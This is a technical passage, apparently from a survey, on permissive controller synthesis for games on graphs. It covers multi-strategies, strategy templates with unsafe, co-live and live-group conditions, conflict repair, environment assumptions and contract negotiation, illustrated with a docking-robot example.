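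A multi-strategy may also choose its set of permitted actions at random, which can make it strictly more permissive. Suppose that one action yields a reward of 1, another yields 0, and the specification requires an expected reward of at least 0.5. A multi-strategy without randomness must always block the zero-reward action, while a randomized one can block it half the time and incur half the penalty.

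With randomness, too, there may be no optimal multi-strategy. Imagine a state where the controller can stay or leave, and a specification that requires it to leave eventually. Blocking "stay" with any probability ε above 0 is enough, because the controller then eventually leaves with probability one. The static penalty is ε, so a smaller ε is always better, but at ε = 0 the controller may stay forever. The example of the robot waiting in the hall has the same problem, with a deadline instead of a probability. Without randomness, an optimum exists whenever a sound multi-strategy does, since there are only finitely many multi-strategies. For random multi-strategies with dynamic penalties, Dräger and colleagues left open whether an optimal one always exists.

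Finding a multi-strategy with a penalty below a given threshold is NP-hard in every variant. The proof encodes the knapsack problem of packing valuable items under a weight limit. The multi-strategy problem is in NP without randomness and in PSPACE with it.

In practice, Dräger and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity over both whole-number and real variables. For multi-strategies without randomness, a variable y(s,a) is 1 if the multi-strategy permits action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. Another variable, x(s), stands for the worst-case expected reward from s. For each of the controller's actions, the program requires

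x(s) ≤ r(s,a) + Σ δ(s,a)(t)·x(t) + (1 − y(s,a)),

where r is the immediate reward, δ(s,a)(t) is the probability of moving to t, and the sum runs over all states t. All expected rewards are first scaled to lie below 1. Blocking an action therefore adds enough to the right-hand side to switch its constraint off. The solver then minimises the total weight of the blocked actions while keeping x at the starting state above the required bound.

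Solvers of this kind produce successively better solutions, each of them sound. A robot that has to replan within seconds can stop the solver early and use the best multi-strategy found so far. Dräger and colleagues implemented the method and applied it to several case studies. The method suits tasks that end, because the specifications concern reaching a target or a finite total. It does not directly cover a requirement such as docking forever.

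### Representing every winning strategy

The approaches so far all exclude some correct controllers, and a later requirement may need one of them. Suppose an engineer computes the counter strategy with a limit of two for docking, then also requires samples from the lab. The counter strategy never lets the robot enter the lab from the hall, so no controller within it can satisfy both requirements, although a controller outside it can.

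*A Compositional Framework for Controller Synthesis* (Baier, Klein and Klüppelholz, 2011) handles objectives one at a time. Its method builds a controller for one objective, treats the controlled system as a new system, and builds a controller for the next. This works only if each controller is as general as possible, so the paper defines a strategy as a generator of decision functions, each of which is a complete rule for choosing actions from past observations. A most general strategy generates all the decision functions that guarantee the objective.

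Baier and colleagues show that finite-state controllers can implement most general strategies for safety objectives and for co-safety objectives, which require something good to happen once. *Compositional Construction of Most General Controllers* (2015) gives algorithms for all omega-regular objectives. The thesis *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers* proves that a most general controller exists for every observation-based omega-regular objective that some controller can enforce. This is consistent with the non-existence theorem, which limits only lists of permitted next moves.

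Zhu and De Giacomo, in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, give a particularly simple description of all winning strategies. LTLf is linear temporal logic interpreted over finite sequences, which suits an agent that finishes one task and then starts another. LTLf synthesis reduces to a game that the controller wins by reaching a goal state. The usual algorithm finds the winning region in layers. Layer 0 contains the goal states, and each further layer contains the states from which the controller can force the play into an earlier layer in one step.

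Zhu and De Giacomo use these layers to define two set-valued strategies. The deferring strategy permits every action that keeps the play in the winning region. The non-deferring strategy permits only actions that bring the play to an earlier layer. Before reaching the goal, the controller must follow the deferring strategy and at some point switch permanently to the non-deferring one. After reaching the goal, it may do anything.

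If the robot has to dock only once, D is in layer 0, H in layer 1 and L in layer 2. In the hall, the deferring strategy permits docking, waiting and going to the lab, while the non-deferring strategy permits only docking. The robot may run errands for any finite time before it switches to the non-deferring strategy, but it must eventually switch.

Zhu and De Giacomo prove that this description covers exactly the winning strategies. Once a controller switches to the non-deferring strategy, every step brings it closer to the goal, so it arrives. Conversely, a winning controller stays in the winning region until it reaches the goal, because outside that region the environment could stop it from arriving. The non-deferring strategy permits the controller's last step before the goal, so the controller has switched by then at the latest. If the robot has to dock repeatedly, it can start over with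 the same pair of strategies after each docking. The robot's strategy template has the same effect.

The exact description also takes little extra time to compute. The usual algorithm already produces the non-deferring strategy as a by-product, and the deferring strategy takes only a few more operations on Boolean formulas. Zhu and De Giacomo extended the synthesis tool Lydia and ran it on 391 solvable benchmarks with a time limit of 300 seconds. Computing both strategies took only slightly longer than the ordinary computation. The comparison leaves out the time to extract one deterministic strategy, which both methods would need. Ordinary LTLf synthesis itself takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

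Someone still has to decide when to switch, and as with any liveness requirement, a program that watches the robot can't detect a violation. With a set-valued strategy, the designer sets the deadline before the robot starts. The exact description leaves the deadline to whatever runs the controller, which can choose a different one each time and take into account what has happened so far.

### Which measure to use

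An engineer who expects to add requirements later should keep an exact description if one is available.

If a simple monitor has to approve every move, a counter is the better choice, because it shows at each step what the robot may still do. The engineer should then base the limit on the application, not on the number of vertices. If the battery lasts forty moves, forty is a sensible basis for the limit, and the excluded controllers would have drained the battery anyway. If the dock door sometimes jams, the limit has to be longer than the longest jam the robot should be able to wait out.

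Penalties make sense when some choices are worth more than others. An engineer can put high weights on the edges that a learned policy uses most, or on the alternatives that matter when a motor fails. For a task that ends, dynamic penalties also account for how often the robot would miss each choice. For a task that never ends, it is safer to fix a maximum delay first and use the average penalty only to compare strategies that stay within it. Otherwise the strategy with the lowest penalty may let the robot stay away from the dock for longer and longer periods.

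## Computing a strategy template

A program that solves a game on a graph also finds which moves bring the controller closer to its goal. Ordinary synthesis keeps one such move for each vertex and discards the rest. In a 2023 paper on parity games, Anand and colleagues change the standard algorithms to keep a strategy template instead. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026), which extends the idea to games with simultaneous moves, describes the extra work as careful bookkeeping.

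### Three conditions on edges

A template combines three kinds of condition:

- An unsafe edge is one that the controller must never take.
- A co-live edge is one that the controller may take only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting vertex of any of them infinitely often, the controller must take at least one edge of the group infinitely often.

Each condition is also a short formula of temporal logic. As before, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF reads "again and again" and FG reads "from some point on". X means "at the next step", so u ∧ X v describes a play that is at u and moves to v. With e as an abbreviation for such a move, an unsafe edge gives the formula G ¬e and a co-live edge gives FG ¬e. A live group Q gives

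GF src(Q) → GF Q,

where src(Q) holds at the starting vertices of the group's edges, and Q holds whenever the play takes one of those edges.

The robot needs one condition of each kind if it must stay out of the pit, keep docking and eventually stop going to the lab:

| Requirement | Condition | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| never P | unsafe edge H→S | G ¬(H ∧ X S) |
| D infinitely often | live group {H→D} | GF H → GF (H ∧ X D) |
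| L only finitely often | co-live edge H→L | FG ¬(H ∧ X L) |

Together these conditions admit very different strategies, for example:

- Always go straight from the hall to the dock.
- Make a thousand trips to the lab, docking after each one, and then never go there again.
- After the nth docking, wait in the hall for n moves before docking again.

Any fixed deadline would rule out the third strategy, and the template does not limit the number of lab visits in the second strategy. However, the template excludes a robot that goes to the lab every other round, even though that robot docks reliably.

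Live groups can't replace co-live edges, because they can only make the controller take certain edges often enough and can't make it stop taking others. A robot that repeats the cycle "dock, wait, lab" forever satisfies the live groups {H→D} and {H→H}, as well as any other group made of edges it keeps using, but it never stops visiting the lab.

A live group of several edges is weaker than a separate live group for each edge. Suppose the hall H has doors to two docks, D and E, and the robot may use either. The single group {H→D, H→E} allows the robot to always use D. The two groups {H→D} and {H→E} would require it to keep using both docks, and it could not satisfy both groups if one door jammed permanently.

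The edges of a group may start at different vertices. If a second hall, K, has a door to the dock, the group {H→D, K→D} lets the robot pass through both halls forever and dock only from K. Separate groups would make it dock from each hall it keeps visiting. In *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nayak (2026) makes the same comparison for assumptions about the environment, which earlier work expressed with single live edges. In one of Nayak's games, two separate live edges are enough for the controller to win, but they exclude some behaviour that meets the objective, whereas one group containing both edges excludes none.

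### Following a template

A strategy follows a template if every play that can arise under the strategy satisfies all the template's formulas. A template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from every vertex of the winning region. A winning template is maximally permissive if every winning strategy follows it.

Every strategy that follows a winning template wins, but the definition does not require the template to permit many strategies. For the docking requirement, a template that marks H→H, H→L and H→S as unsafe is also winning, although it permits only "always go to D". How much a template permits therefore depends on how the algorithm builds it.

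For a safety requirement, the list of unsafe edges is maximally permissive. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives need more than this list because the controller must also make progress inside the winning region.

### Working backwards from a goal

The algorithms for progress start from a set U of vertices and look for the vertices that lead into it. They use two kinds of step:

- The controllable predecessors of U are the vertices from which the controller can force the play into U in one move. They are the controller's vertices with at least one edge into U and the environment's vertices with all their edges into U.
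- The universal predecessors of U are the vertices of either player with all their edges into U. From these, the play enters U whatever anyone chooses.

An attractor is the set obtained by starting with U and repeating one of these steps until it adds no new vertices. The controller's attractor contains every vertex from which the controller can force a visit to U in finitely many moves. The universal attractor contains every vertex from which every play reaches U. Swapping the players' roles in the first step gives the environment's attractor.

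The controller's attractor of the dock is {D, H, L}, because the hall has an edge to the dock and the lab leads to the hall. The universal attractor of the dock contains only D, because a robot in the hall can also move elsewhere. The environment's attractor of the pit is {S, P}, the two vertices that the safety algorithm rejected.

The controller has to force progress only where its own attractor extends beyond the universal one, and the Büchi algorithm puts its live groups there.

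### Live groups for a Büchi objective

To build a template for "visit the goal set infinitely often", the algorithm first solves the Büchi game in the standard way. It marks the controller's edges that leave the winning region as unsafe and then ignores everything outside the region. The remaining steps cover the region layer by layer:

1. Start with the goal set.
2. Extend the current set to its universal attractor, and call the result A.
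3. Let B be the controller's vertices outside A that have an edge into A. The edges from B to A form a new live group.
4. Take A and B together as the current set, and return to step 2 until the set covers the whole winning region.

For the robot, the winning region is {D, H, L} and H→S is unsafe. The universal attractor of the dock contains only the dock, so A is {D}. The hall is the only vertex outside A with an edge to D, so B is {H} and the first live group is {H→D}. The lab then joins automatically, because its only edge leads to the hall.

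If the robot could also wait in the lab, the lab would no longer join automatically. The algorithm would put the lab into the next B and add a second live group, {L→H}. The robot could then stay in the lab for any finite time, but not forever.

The layers cover the whole winning region. If the algorithm stopped with some of its vertices left over, no controller vertex among them would have an edge into the current set, and every environment vertex among them would have an edge that avoids it. The environment could then keep the play away from the goal forever, so these vertices would not belong to the winning region.

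A similar argument shows that every strategy following the template wins. If the layers are numbered outwards from the goal, each play has a lowest layer that it visits infinitely often. If this layer lies above the goal, the play keeps visiting either a vertex that always leads to a lower layer or a vertex of B. In the second case, the live group makes the controller enter A infinitely often, and from there the play has to move to a lower layer. Either way, the play visits a lower layer infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of the lowest one.

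The template also stays small because each controller vertex joins B at most once. Each edge therefore belongs to at most one live group, so the groups together contain no more edges than the graph.

### Co-live edges for a co-Büchi objective

In the robot's co-Büchi objective, the good set, where the play must eventually stay, is every vertex except the lab. The algorithm again finds the winning region, marks the edges that leave it as unsafe and works inside it:

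1. Find the largest part of the good set in which the controller can keep the play forever, using the safety algorithm. Call it A, and mark every edge that leaves A as co-live.
2. Let B be the vertices outside A from which the controller can force the play into A in one move. Mark every edge from B that does not lead into A as co-live, and add B to A.
3. Repeat step 2 until it finds no new vertices.
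4. Remove A from the graph. If any vertices remain, return to step 1 with those.

On its own, the requirement "L only finitely often" gives no unsafe edges, because a robot at the bottom of the pit never visits the lab again. In the first step, A is {D, H, S, P}, and the only edge leaving it is H→L, which becomes co-live. The algorithm then adds the lab as B, whose only edge leads into A, so it marks no other edges.

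In Anand and colleagues' pseudocode, B contains every vertex from which the controller can force the play into A, including those already in A. Taken literally, this definition would make all nine edges of the robot's graph co-live. But the paper's proof that its templates are conflict-free relies on the algorithm marking an edge co-live only if the edge's starting vertex has another choice. B therefore has to mean only the newly added vertices, as in the steps above.

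The fourth step matters when the environment can keep the play away from the first safe set without making the controller lose. Suppose the robot starts in a storeroom whose only door opens into the lab, and the environment decides whether and when to open it. The storeroom isn't in the first A, since the environment can send the robot from there to the lab. The controller can't force the robot out of the storeroom either. But the robot wins from the storeroom, because it either stays there forever or passes through the lab once and then avoids it. Only the storeroom remains after the first pass, and the second pass identifies it as a safe set of its own.

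After the controller has taken its last co-live edge, a play can move closer to the safe set found in the same pass, remain in that set, or move to vertices that an earlier pass removed. It can't return from those vertices to ones removed in a later pass, because only a co-live edge leads back. There are finitely many passes, so the play eventually remains in one safe set. The template therefore works, because every safe set lies inside the good set.

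### Parity objectives

A parity objective combines the two kinds of progress, since the controller's goal is for high even priorities to recur and high odd ones to stop recurring. Zielonka's algorithm, a standard method for solving parity games, splits the game by its highest priority and solves the smaller parts recursively. Anand and colleagues add live groups and co-live edges where the algorithm recombines the parts.

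If the highest priority d is even, the algorithm sets aside the controller's attractor of the vertices with priority d and solves the rest of the graph. If the controller wins everywhere in the rest, it wins the whole graph, because it can force any play that enters the attractor infinitely often to visit priority d infinitely often, and any other play eventually stays in the part already solved. The algorithm therefore keeps the template for the rest and adds live groups that lead through the attractor to the vertices with priority d. A controller vertex with only one edge inside the attractor still needs a live group if it also has an edge that leads out.

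If the environment wins from some of the remaining vertices, the algorithm removes the environment's attractor to those vertices, discards the conditions recorded so far, and starts over on the vertices that are left.

If d is odd, the algorithm instead sets aside the environment's attractor of the vertices with priority d and solves the rest. If the controller wins nowhere in the rest, it loses the whole graph. Otherwise it wins from some set W₀, and the environment has no edge out of W₀. The algorithm marks the controller's edges that leave W₀ as co-live and adds live groups that lead to W₀ from the vertices where the controller can force the play into it. It then solves the remaining vertices separately.

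The edges that leave W₀ are co-live rather than unsafe because the controller can still win after leaving W₀ a finite number of times. After the recursion ends, the algorithm marks as unsafe only the edges that lead from the controller's final winning region to its losing vertices.

Anand and colleagues illustrate the recursion on a game with eight vertices. Vertex a has priority 1, b has 4, c has 5, d has 6, e and f have 2, g has 1 and h has 3. The controller wins from every vertex. The algorithm moves down the table as it sets vertices aside, then fills in the last column from the bottom up as the recursive calls return.

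| Vertices in the current graph | Highest priority | Vertices set aside | Condition recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h | 6 | d, h | live group {h→d} |
| a, b, c, e, f, g | 5 | c | co-live edge b→c |
| a, b, e, f, g | 4 | a, b | live group {a→b} |
| e, f, g | 2 | e, f, g | live groups {g→f} and {f→f} |

In the last row, the controller can reach priority 2 from every vertex, so the recursion ends. One level up, the live group {a→b} makes the play visit priority 4 infinitely often if it keeps returning to a. At the next level, the controller wins from a, b, e, f and g, and must eventually stop moving from b to c. It needs no live group at c, because the play leaves c for the winning set anyway. At the top, the live group {h→d} ensures that a play that keeps visiting h also keeps visiting priority 6.

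The finished template allows plays to win with different even priorities. A play may visit priority 6 infinitely often, or eventually stay among the lower-priority vertices and win there with 4 or 2.

The robot's combined objective has priority 2 on the dock, 3 on the lab and 1 elsewhere. The controller cannot win from the stairs or the pit, so the edge H→S is unsafe. The algorithm then sets the lab aside and solves the graph made of D and H. The highest priority there is 2, and the controller can reach it from both vertices, which gives the live group {H→D}. When the algorithm adds the lab back, the edge H→L leads out of the set already won and becomes co-live. The lab needs no live group, since its only edge leads back to the hall. The recursion produces the same three conditions as the separate algorithms.

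### What the extra bookkeeping costs

For a graph with n vertices and m edges, computing a template takes O(m) time for a safety objective and O(nm) time for a Büchi or co-Büchi objective. The standard algorithm for solving Büchi games already takes O(nm) time. Computing the live groups takes at most n further rounds, because each round adds at least one vertex, and each round takes O(m) time.

For a parity objective with highest priority d, a template can be computed in O(n^(d+O(1))) time, the same bound as for finding a single strategy with Zielonka's algorithm. Other algorithms have a better, quasi-polynomial bound for solving parity games.

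### Winning strategies that a template excludes

Templates for progress objectives are not always maximally permissive. Anand and colleagues show this with a three-vertex game in which the play must visit d infinitely often. The controller moves at a and d, and the environment moves at b. The controller can move from a to either d or b, and the environment can move from b to either d or a. The algorithm returns the live group {a→d}.

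A controller can also win by going from d to a and then to b. If the environment returns the play to a, the controller goes straight to d, so the play is always back at d within four moves. But if the environment always moves from b to d, the play repeats a, b, d forever. It visits a infinitely often without ever taking a→d, so this strategy does not follow the template even though it wins.

*Strategy Templates*, a later overview by Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, explains that a template can miss strategies with memory that relax when the environment unexpectedly helps. In the example, the play enters the goal through the environment's edge b→d, but a live group contains only the controller's edges.

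For a Büchi objective, a live group can exclude a winning play only if, from some point on, the play enters A only through the environment's edges. A winning play that keeps visiting B must also keep entering A from outside, and whenever it enters from a controller vertex, that vertex belongs to B and the edge belongs to the live group. Inside the robot's winning region the environment has no choices, so the template for docking admits every winning strategy.

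Even a memoryless strategy can fall outside a template. In a variant of the example, the environment can move from b to d or to a new controller vertex c, but no longer to a. From c, the controller can go to d or to a. The live group is now {a→d, c→d}. The memoryless strategy that always goes from a to b, from c to d and from d to a is winning, yet the environment can again make the play repeat a, b, d without using either edge of the group. The counter construction of Bernet and colleagues would allow this strategy, since it allows every memoryless winning strategy. But a template allows strategies with ever longer delays that any fixed counter excludes, so neither method is more permissive in every game.

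Co-live edges can exclude winning strategies for a similar reason. Suppose the robot must eventually stop visiting the lab, and the hall has a lift that the environment can send either to the lab or back to the hall. The edge into the lift is co-live because the robot can't be sure of avoiding the lab once it is inside. But the robot could also win by using the lift until it first ends up in the lab and then avoiding both the lift and the lab forever, since it would visit the lab at most once. This strategy violates the template because the robot would use the lift infinitely often if the lift always returned it to the hall.

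Parity templates can also exclude strategies that win with a low even priority when a higher even priority is available. If the hall has priority 0, the lab 1 and the dock 2, a robot that waits in the hall forever wins, because 0 is even. But the algorithm finds that the controller can reach priority 2 from everywhere in the winning region, so it records {H→D} without checking for other ways to win. A robot that follows the template has to keep docking, so it can't wait in the hall forever. In the eight-vertex game in Figure 3 of the 2023 paper, the group {f→f} is similarly unnecessary for winning, since f has priority 2.

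A conditional live group avoids this last kind of loss in the robot's case, because it applies only if the play visits a chosen set of vertices infinitely often. If that set is the lab, the robot can wait in the hall forever, but it must keep docking if it keeps going to the lab. Nayak uses such groups, along with unsafe and co-live edges, to describe what a controller assumes about its environment. These assumptions allow every play that satisfies the objective, and the algorithm computes them in O(n⁴) time even for parity objectives.

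Because the two players cooperate, Nayak's live groups don't exclude winning plays. The algorithm first adds every vertex from which the controller can make progress alone. After that, a play can enter the resulting set only along an environment edge, and the live group contains every such edge. A strategy template must guarantee a win against a hostile environment, so it can't rely on the environment's edges in this way.

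The most general controllers of Baier and colleagues contain every winning strategy, including those that a template leaves out. Anand and colleagues describe these controllers as more complicated than templates and as requiring more computation, but they had no implementation to measure the difference with.

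## Running, combining and repairing a template

A template limits what may happen over an infinite play but doesn't pick the next move, so a robot can't run it directly. A program can pick each move with very little work. It can also add a requirement or remove a broken action by editing the template's lists of edges, and it has to redo earlier work only if the edits leave some vertex without a usable edge.

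### Extracting a controller

Anand and colleagues extract a strategy from a template in two steps:

1. Delete all unsafe and co-live edges.
2. At each controller vertex in the winning region, take the remaining edges in turn.

In the robot example, the robot must stay out of the pit, keep docking and eventually stop going to the lab. The first step deletes H→S and H→L, which leaves H→H and H→D. The robot then alternates between waiting in the hall and going to the dock. It never takes an unsafe or co-live edge. If it keeps returning to a vertex, it takes every remaining edge there infinitely often, so it also satisfies the live groups. Extracting the controller takes O(m) time for m edges, and the controller only needs to store the last edge it took at each vertex.

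This controller is correct, but it waits every other time for no reason. A designer can drop H→H from the rotation because no live group contains it. The extracted controller also never visits the lab, although the template allows any finite number of visits. A planner or learned policy can use that freedom by choosing its own moves within the template.

The extraction works only if enough edges remain after the first step. Anand and colleagues call a template conflict-free if it meets two conditions:

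- Every controller vertex has an outgoing edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live.
- For every live group, every starting vertex of the group has an edge in that group that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

If the first condition fails at a vertex, a robot that keeps returning there eventually has no permitted move. If only the second fails, the robot can keep moving, but the rotation no longer satisfies the live group. A program can check both conditions vertex by vertex in linear time. A template computed for a single parity objective always meets them, so conflicts arise only when someone changes the requirements or the graph.

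The second condition is stricter than necessary. In the earlier example with two halls, the live group was {H→D, K→D}. If H→D becomes co-live, the check reports a conflict at H, even though a robot that moves on to K and docks from there would still satisfy the group. With the stricter condition, the program doesn't have to work out whether the robot can reach K.

### Adding a requirement

When a new requirement arrives, the program computes a template for that requirement alone and joins it to the existing one. The joined template contains all the unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups of both templates, and its winning region is the intersection of their winning regions. A strategy that follows the joined template follows both original templates, so it satisfies both requirements.

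Suppose the robot must visit the dock or the lab infinitely often, which gives the live group {H→D, H→L}. The engineer then adds that the robot may visit the lab only finitely often, which makes H→L co-live. The combined template has no conflict, because the group still contains a usable edge, H→D. If the first template had a separate live group for each edge, the group {H→L} would conflict with the new requirement.

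If the joined template does have conflicts, the robot has to stop visiting the conflicted vertices eventually. Anand and colleagues add this as a further requirement:

1. List the conflicted vertices.
2. In every parity objective, give these vertices an odd priority that no even priority exceeds.
3. Restrict the graph to the vertices that are winning for every objective separately.
4. Recompute all the templates, join them and check again.

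With the new priority, a play that visits a conflicted vertex infinitely often loses. Each changed objective is therefore equivalent to the old one plus the requirement that the play eventually avoid the conflicted vertices.

Repair succeeds on a different floor plan. From the dock, the robot can go to a hall or an office. From the hall, it can wait or return to the dock. From the office, it can wait or leave through the lab, which leads back to the dock. The robot must dock infinitely often but visit the lab only finitely often. The first requirement gives a live group containing hall→dock and office→lab, and the second makes office→lab co-live. The office is conflicted because its only edge in the group is co-live.

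In the next round, the program also requires the robot to eventually stop visiting the office. In the new templates, dock→office is co-live and office→lab no longer is. The robot may visit the office a few times, leaving through the lab each time, and must then move only between the hall and the dock. This template has no conflicts.

Each repair either shrinks the region or adds a vertex that the robot must eventually avoid, so a graph with n vertices needs at most about n² rounds. For k objectives with priorities up to 2d + 1, the procedure takes O(kn^(2d+3)) time. The exponent depends only on the objective with the most priorities. In the standard complete algorithm for several parity objectives, a generalisation of Zielonka's, the exponent grows with the total number of priorities across all objectives.

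### A solution that the method misses

The procedure is sound, meaning that the controller can win from every vertex the procedure returns. It isn't complete, because it may miss some or all of the vertices from which the controller can win.

This can happen on the robot's own graph. Leave out the stairs and the pit, and give the robot two requirements:

- It may visit the lab only finitely often.
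- It must satisfy the parity objective with priority 0 on the hall, 1 on the dock and 2 on the lab.

The robot can meet both by waiting in the hall forever. It then never visits the lab, and the highest recurring priority is 0, which is even.

The first requirement makes H→L co-live. For the second, the parity algorithm records the live group {H→L}, which rules out waiting forever, as {H→D} did in the earlier parity example. The joined template therefore requires the robot to use H→L infinitely often if it keeps returning to the hall, but also allows it to use H→L only finitely often. The program reports a conflict at H and adds the requirement that the robot eventually stop visiting the hall. The dock and the lab both lead straight back to the hall, so no play can meet this requirement, and the program reports that there is no solution.

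Anand and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the method returns an empty winning region although the controller can win from every vertex. The mistake happens before the program joins the templates, and no later step restores the option of waiting. A designer who gets a negative answer from this method should therefore check it with a complete solver.

### Losing an action

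When a robot permanently loses an action, the program marks the corresponding edge as unsafe and checks for conflicts. Suppose the robot must visit the dock or the lab infinitely often, and the door to the dock breaks. The live group {H→D, H→L} still has a usable edge, H→L, so the program can extract a new controller in linear time without solving the game again.

If the check finds a conflict, the program removes the broken edges from the graph and computes a new template. Suppose the robot can also reach the dock through a corridor K, which leads to the dock or back to the hall. The original live group is {H→D, K→D}. Losing H→D causes a conflict at H, and the new computation replaces the group with {K→D} and {H→K}. For permanent faults, this procedure is complete, meaning that it finds a winning controller if one still exists with the remaining edges.

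Some edges are unavailable only from time to time, like a door that sometimes jams. Treating them as permanently broken would be wasteful, so Anand and colleagues let the controller choose among the edges currently available. At a vertex with live groups, it takes the available edges of those groups in turn. If none of them is available, it takes an available edge outside the groups that is neither unsafe nor co-live. The controller has to know which edges are available now, but not when the others will be available again.

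This controller wins if two conditions hold. First, every controller vertex must have an edge that never fails and is neither unsafe nor co-live, so that the robot always has an edge to take. Second, if a play visits a vertex infinitely often, every unreliable edge from that vertex must be available on infinitely many of those visits. The robot with the jamming dock door can meet the first condition by waiting or visiting the lab.

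The second condition can fail even if the door opens infinitely often, because the door might open only while the robot is in the lab, and then the robot never gets through. The condition is unnecessary if the template stays conflict-free without any of the unreliable edges, since the robot then doesn't need them.

If some vertex has no reliable edge, the paper offers no general way to compute a new controller. But the check identifies these vertices, so engineers know which actuators need extra maintenance or protective hardware.

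### How often conflicts occurred in tests

Anand and colleagues implemented these methods in a prototype called PeSTel and tested it on games adapted from SYNTCOMP, the synthesis competition. They converted about 200 games into combinations of small parity objectives and created over 1,400 more by adding random parity objectives to existing games. They compared PeSTel with GenZiel, an implementation of the generalised Zielonka algorithm, allowing ten seconds per game.

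| Games and order of requirements | PeSTel, mean time | GenZiel, mean time | Games in which PeSTel was faster | PeSTel timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 converted games, all at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% | 0 |
| Over 1,400 games with random objectives, all at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% | 1 |
| Over 1,400 games with random objectives, one by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% | 2 |

GenZiel had no timeouts. When the requirements arrived one by one, it had to solve the game from scratch each time, while PeSTel could reuse its earlier templates. PeSTel's advantage grew with the number of requirements.

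When all the requirements were known from the start, PeSTel was still faster in most games, but a few slow ones raised its mean running time above GenZiel's. The slow games were the ones the controller could not win from any vertex. GenZiel detects this quickly, but PeSTel does so only after processing most of the requirements separately.

PeSTel found the complete winning region in every game it finished, so the missed solutions described above did not occur in these tests. But most of the games used random objectives, which makes the results better evidence about speed than about how often a real project's requirements would conflict.

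For the fault tests, Anand and colleagues declared a random selection of edges faulty in over 200 parity games and checked the existing templates for conflicts. Even with 30% of the edges faulty, most games had no conflict, and the conflicts in the others affected only a small share of the vertices. Real faults may cause more conflicts than random ones, because a robot whose motor fails, for example, may lose the same action at every vertex at once.

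### Asking the environment for help

All these methods treat the environment as hostile. This is too pessimistic if the environment is another machine whose software is still being written. Suppose a lift at the stairs carries the robot either to the hall or into the pit. The robot can't win from the stairs against a hostile lift, but its designers can ask the lift's designers to rule out the pit.

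Such a request is an environment assumption, a condition on the environment's behaviour under which the controller can win. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, call an assumption sufficient if some controller can guarantee that either the assumption fails or the specification holds. They look for assumptions that restrict the environment as little as possible, but show that there is no single weakest one. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that minimal safety assumptions are easy to compute, but finding minimal liveness assumptions is NP-hard.

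Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, give up minimality and look for assumptions with three properties:

- Sufficient: if the environment obeys the assumption, the controller can win from every vertex where the two players could win by cooperating.
- Implementable: the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does.
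- Permissive: every play that meets the specification also satisfies the assumption.

The assumption "the lift never takes the robot into the pit" is sufficient for the docking requirement because, under it, a robot on the stairs always gets back to the hall, from which it can dock. The assumption is implementable because the lift alone chooses between the hall and the pit. It is also permissive because a robot in the pit never docks again, so the assumption excludes no successful play.

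The assumption "the lift brings the robot back to the hall again and again" is not implementable, because the robot can make it false by staying off the stairs. A controller that must dock only if the assumption holds would then never have to dock. The vacuum-cleaning robot that parks beside a door exploits its assumption in the same way.

Permissiveness matters because the other component has its own specification to satisfy. In an example by Anand and colleagues, one component needs the play to eventually stay within v₁ and v₂, while the other needs it to stay at v₁. The first component could assume that the second takes a certain edge out of v₁ infinitely often whenever v₁ recurs. This assumption is sufficient and implementable, but it prevents the second component from staying at v₁. A permissive assumption only requires the second component to eventually stop using a different edge,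 so both components can satisfy their specifications.

These assumptions, like Nayak's, combine unsafe edges, co-live edges and conditional live groups of the environment. Anand and colleagues tried their tool, SImPA, on a standard problem in which an arbiter shares one resource between two clients. No arbiter can do this correctly unless the clients' behaviour is restricted. The restrictions SImPA found were similar to those common in the literature, but left the clients more freedom.

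If the environment breaks its assumption while the system runs, the original guarantee no longer applies. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) handles this by changing the specification. In GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic, the system must meet certain initial, permanent and recurring conditions provided that the environment meets its own. The revised specification must allow the behaviour that broke the assumption and still have a correct controller. Dropping every assumption and guarantee would achieve this, so the difficulty is keeping as much as possible of what the engineer originally wanted. With a template, by contrast, the specification stays the same and only the controller changes.

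### Contracts between two controllers

When two controllers need each other's help, an assume-guarantee contract can specify what each assumes about the other and what it guarantees in return. Each controller's guarantee must imply the other's assumption.

The promises need careful wording. Suppose two robots share a doorway, and each promises that, as long as the other keeps clearing the doorway, it will also keep clearing it and do its own job. If both stand in the doorway forever, neither does its job, but neither has broken its promise, because the condition in each promise is false.

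Anand, Schmuck and Nayak (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, avoid this by making the guarantees unconditional. If controller i has the objective Φᵢ, the assumption Aᵢ and the guarantee Gᵢ, it must satisfy

Gᵢ ∧ (Aᵢ → Φᵢ).

Both guarantees now hold whatever happens. Since each guarantee implies the other controller's assumption, both assumptions hold as well, and so do both objectives.

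Circular promises are less of a problem for safety requirements, because a violation happens at a definite moment and some robot must break its promise first. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a shared safety requirement into one promise per learning agent. The promises together must imply the shared requirement, and each agent may rely on all the others' promises.

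For parity objectives, the two controllers in Anand, Schmuck and Nayak's method negotiate a contract over several rounds:

1. Each controller computes a strategy template for itself and a permissive assumption on the other.
2. The controllers exchange their assumptions, and each adds the one it receives to its own template.
3. If both joined templates are conflict-free, the negotiation ends.
4. Otherwise, each controller passes on the region where it could win with help and the vertices that the play must eventually stop visiting. Both add these restrictions to their objectives and return to the first step.

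In the paper's main example, two factory robots collect material from the same cell. The first robot can't do its job if the second parks there, so it assumes that the second will always leave. The second robot adds this condition to its own template. When the negotiation ends, each robot can choose any strategy that follows its final template, without knowing the other's choice. The robots don't have to share their objectives during the negotiation, although the vertices they exchange in the fourth step reveal something about those objectives.

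The negotiation always ends in O(n⁶) time. It is also complete, meaning it finds a contract whenever two cooperating controllers could meet both objectives. It is complete because each permissive assumption keeps every play that satisfies its controller's objective, and the restrictions in the fourth step don't exclude any play that satisfies both objectives.

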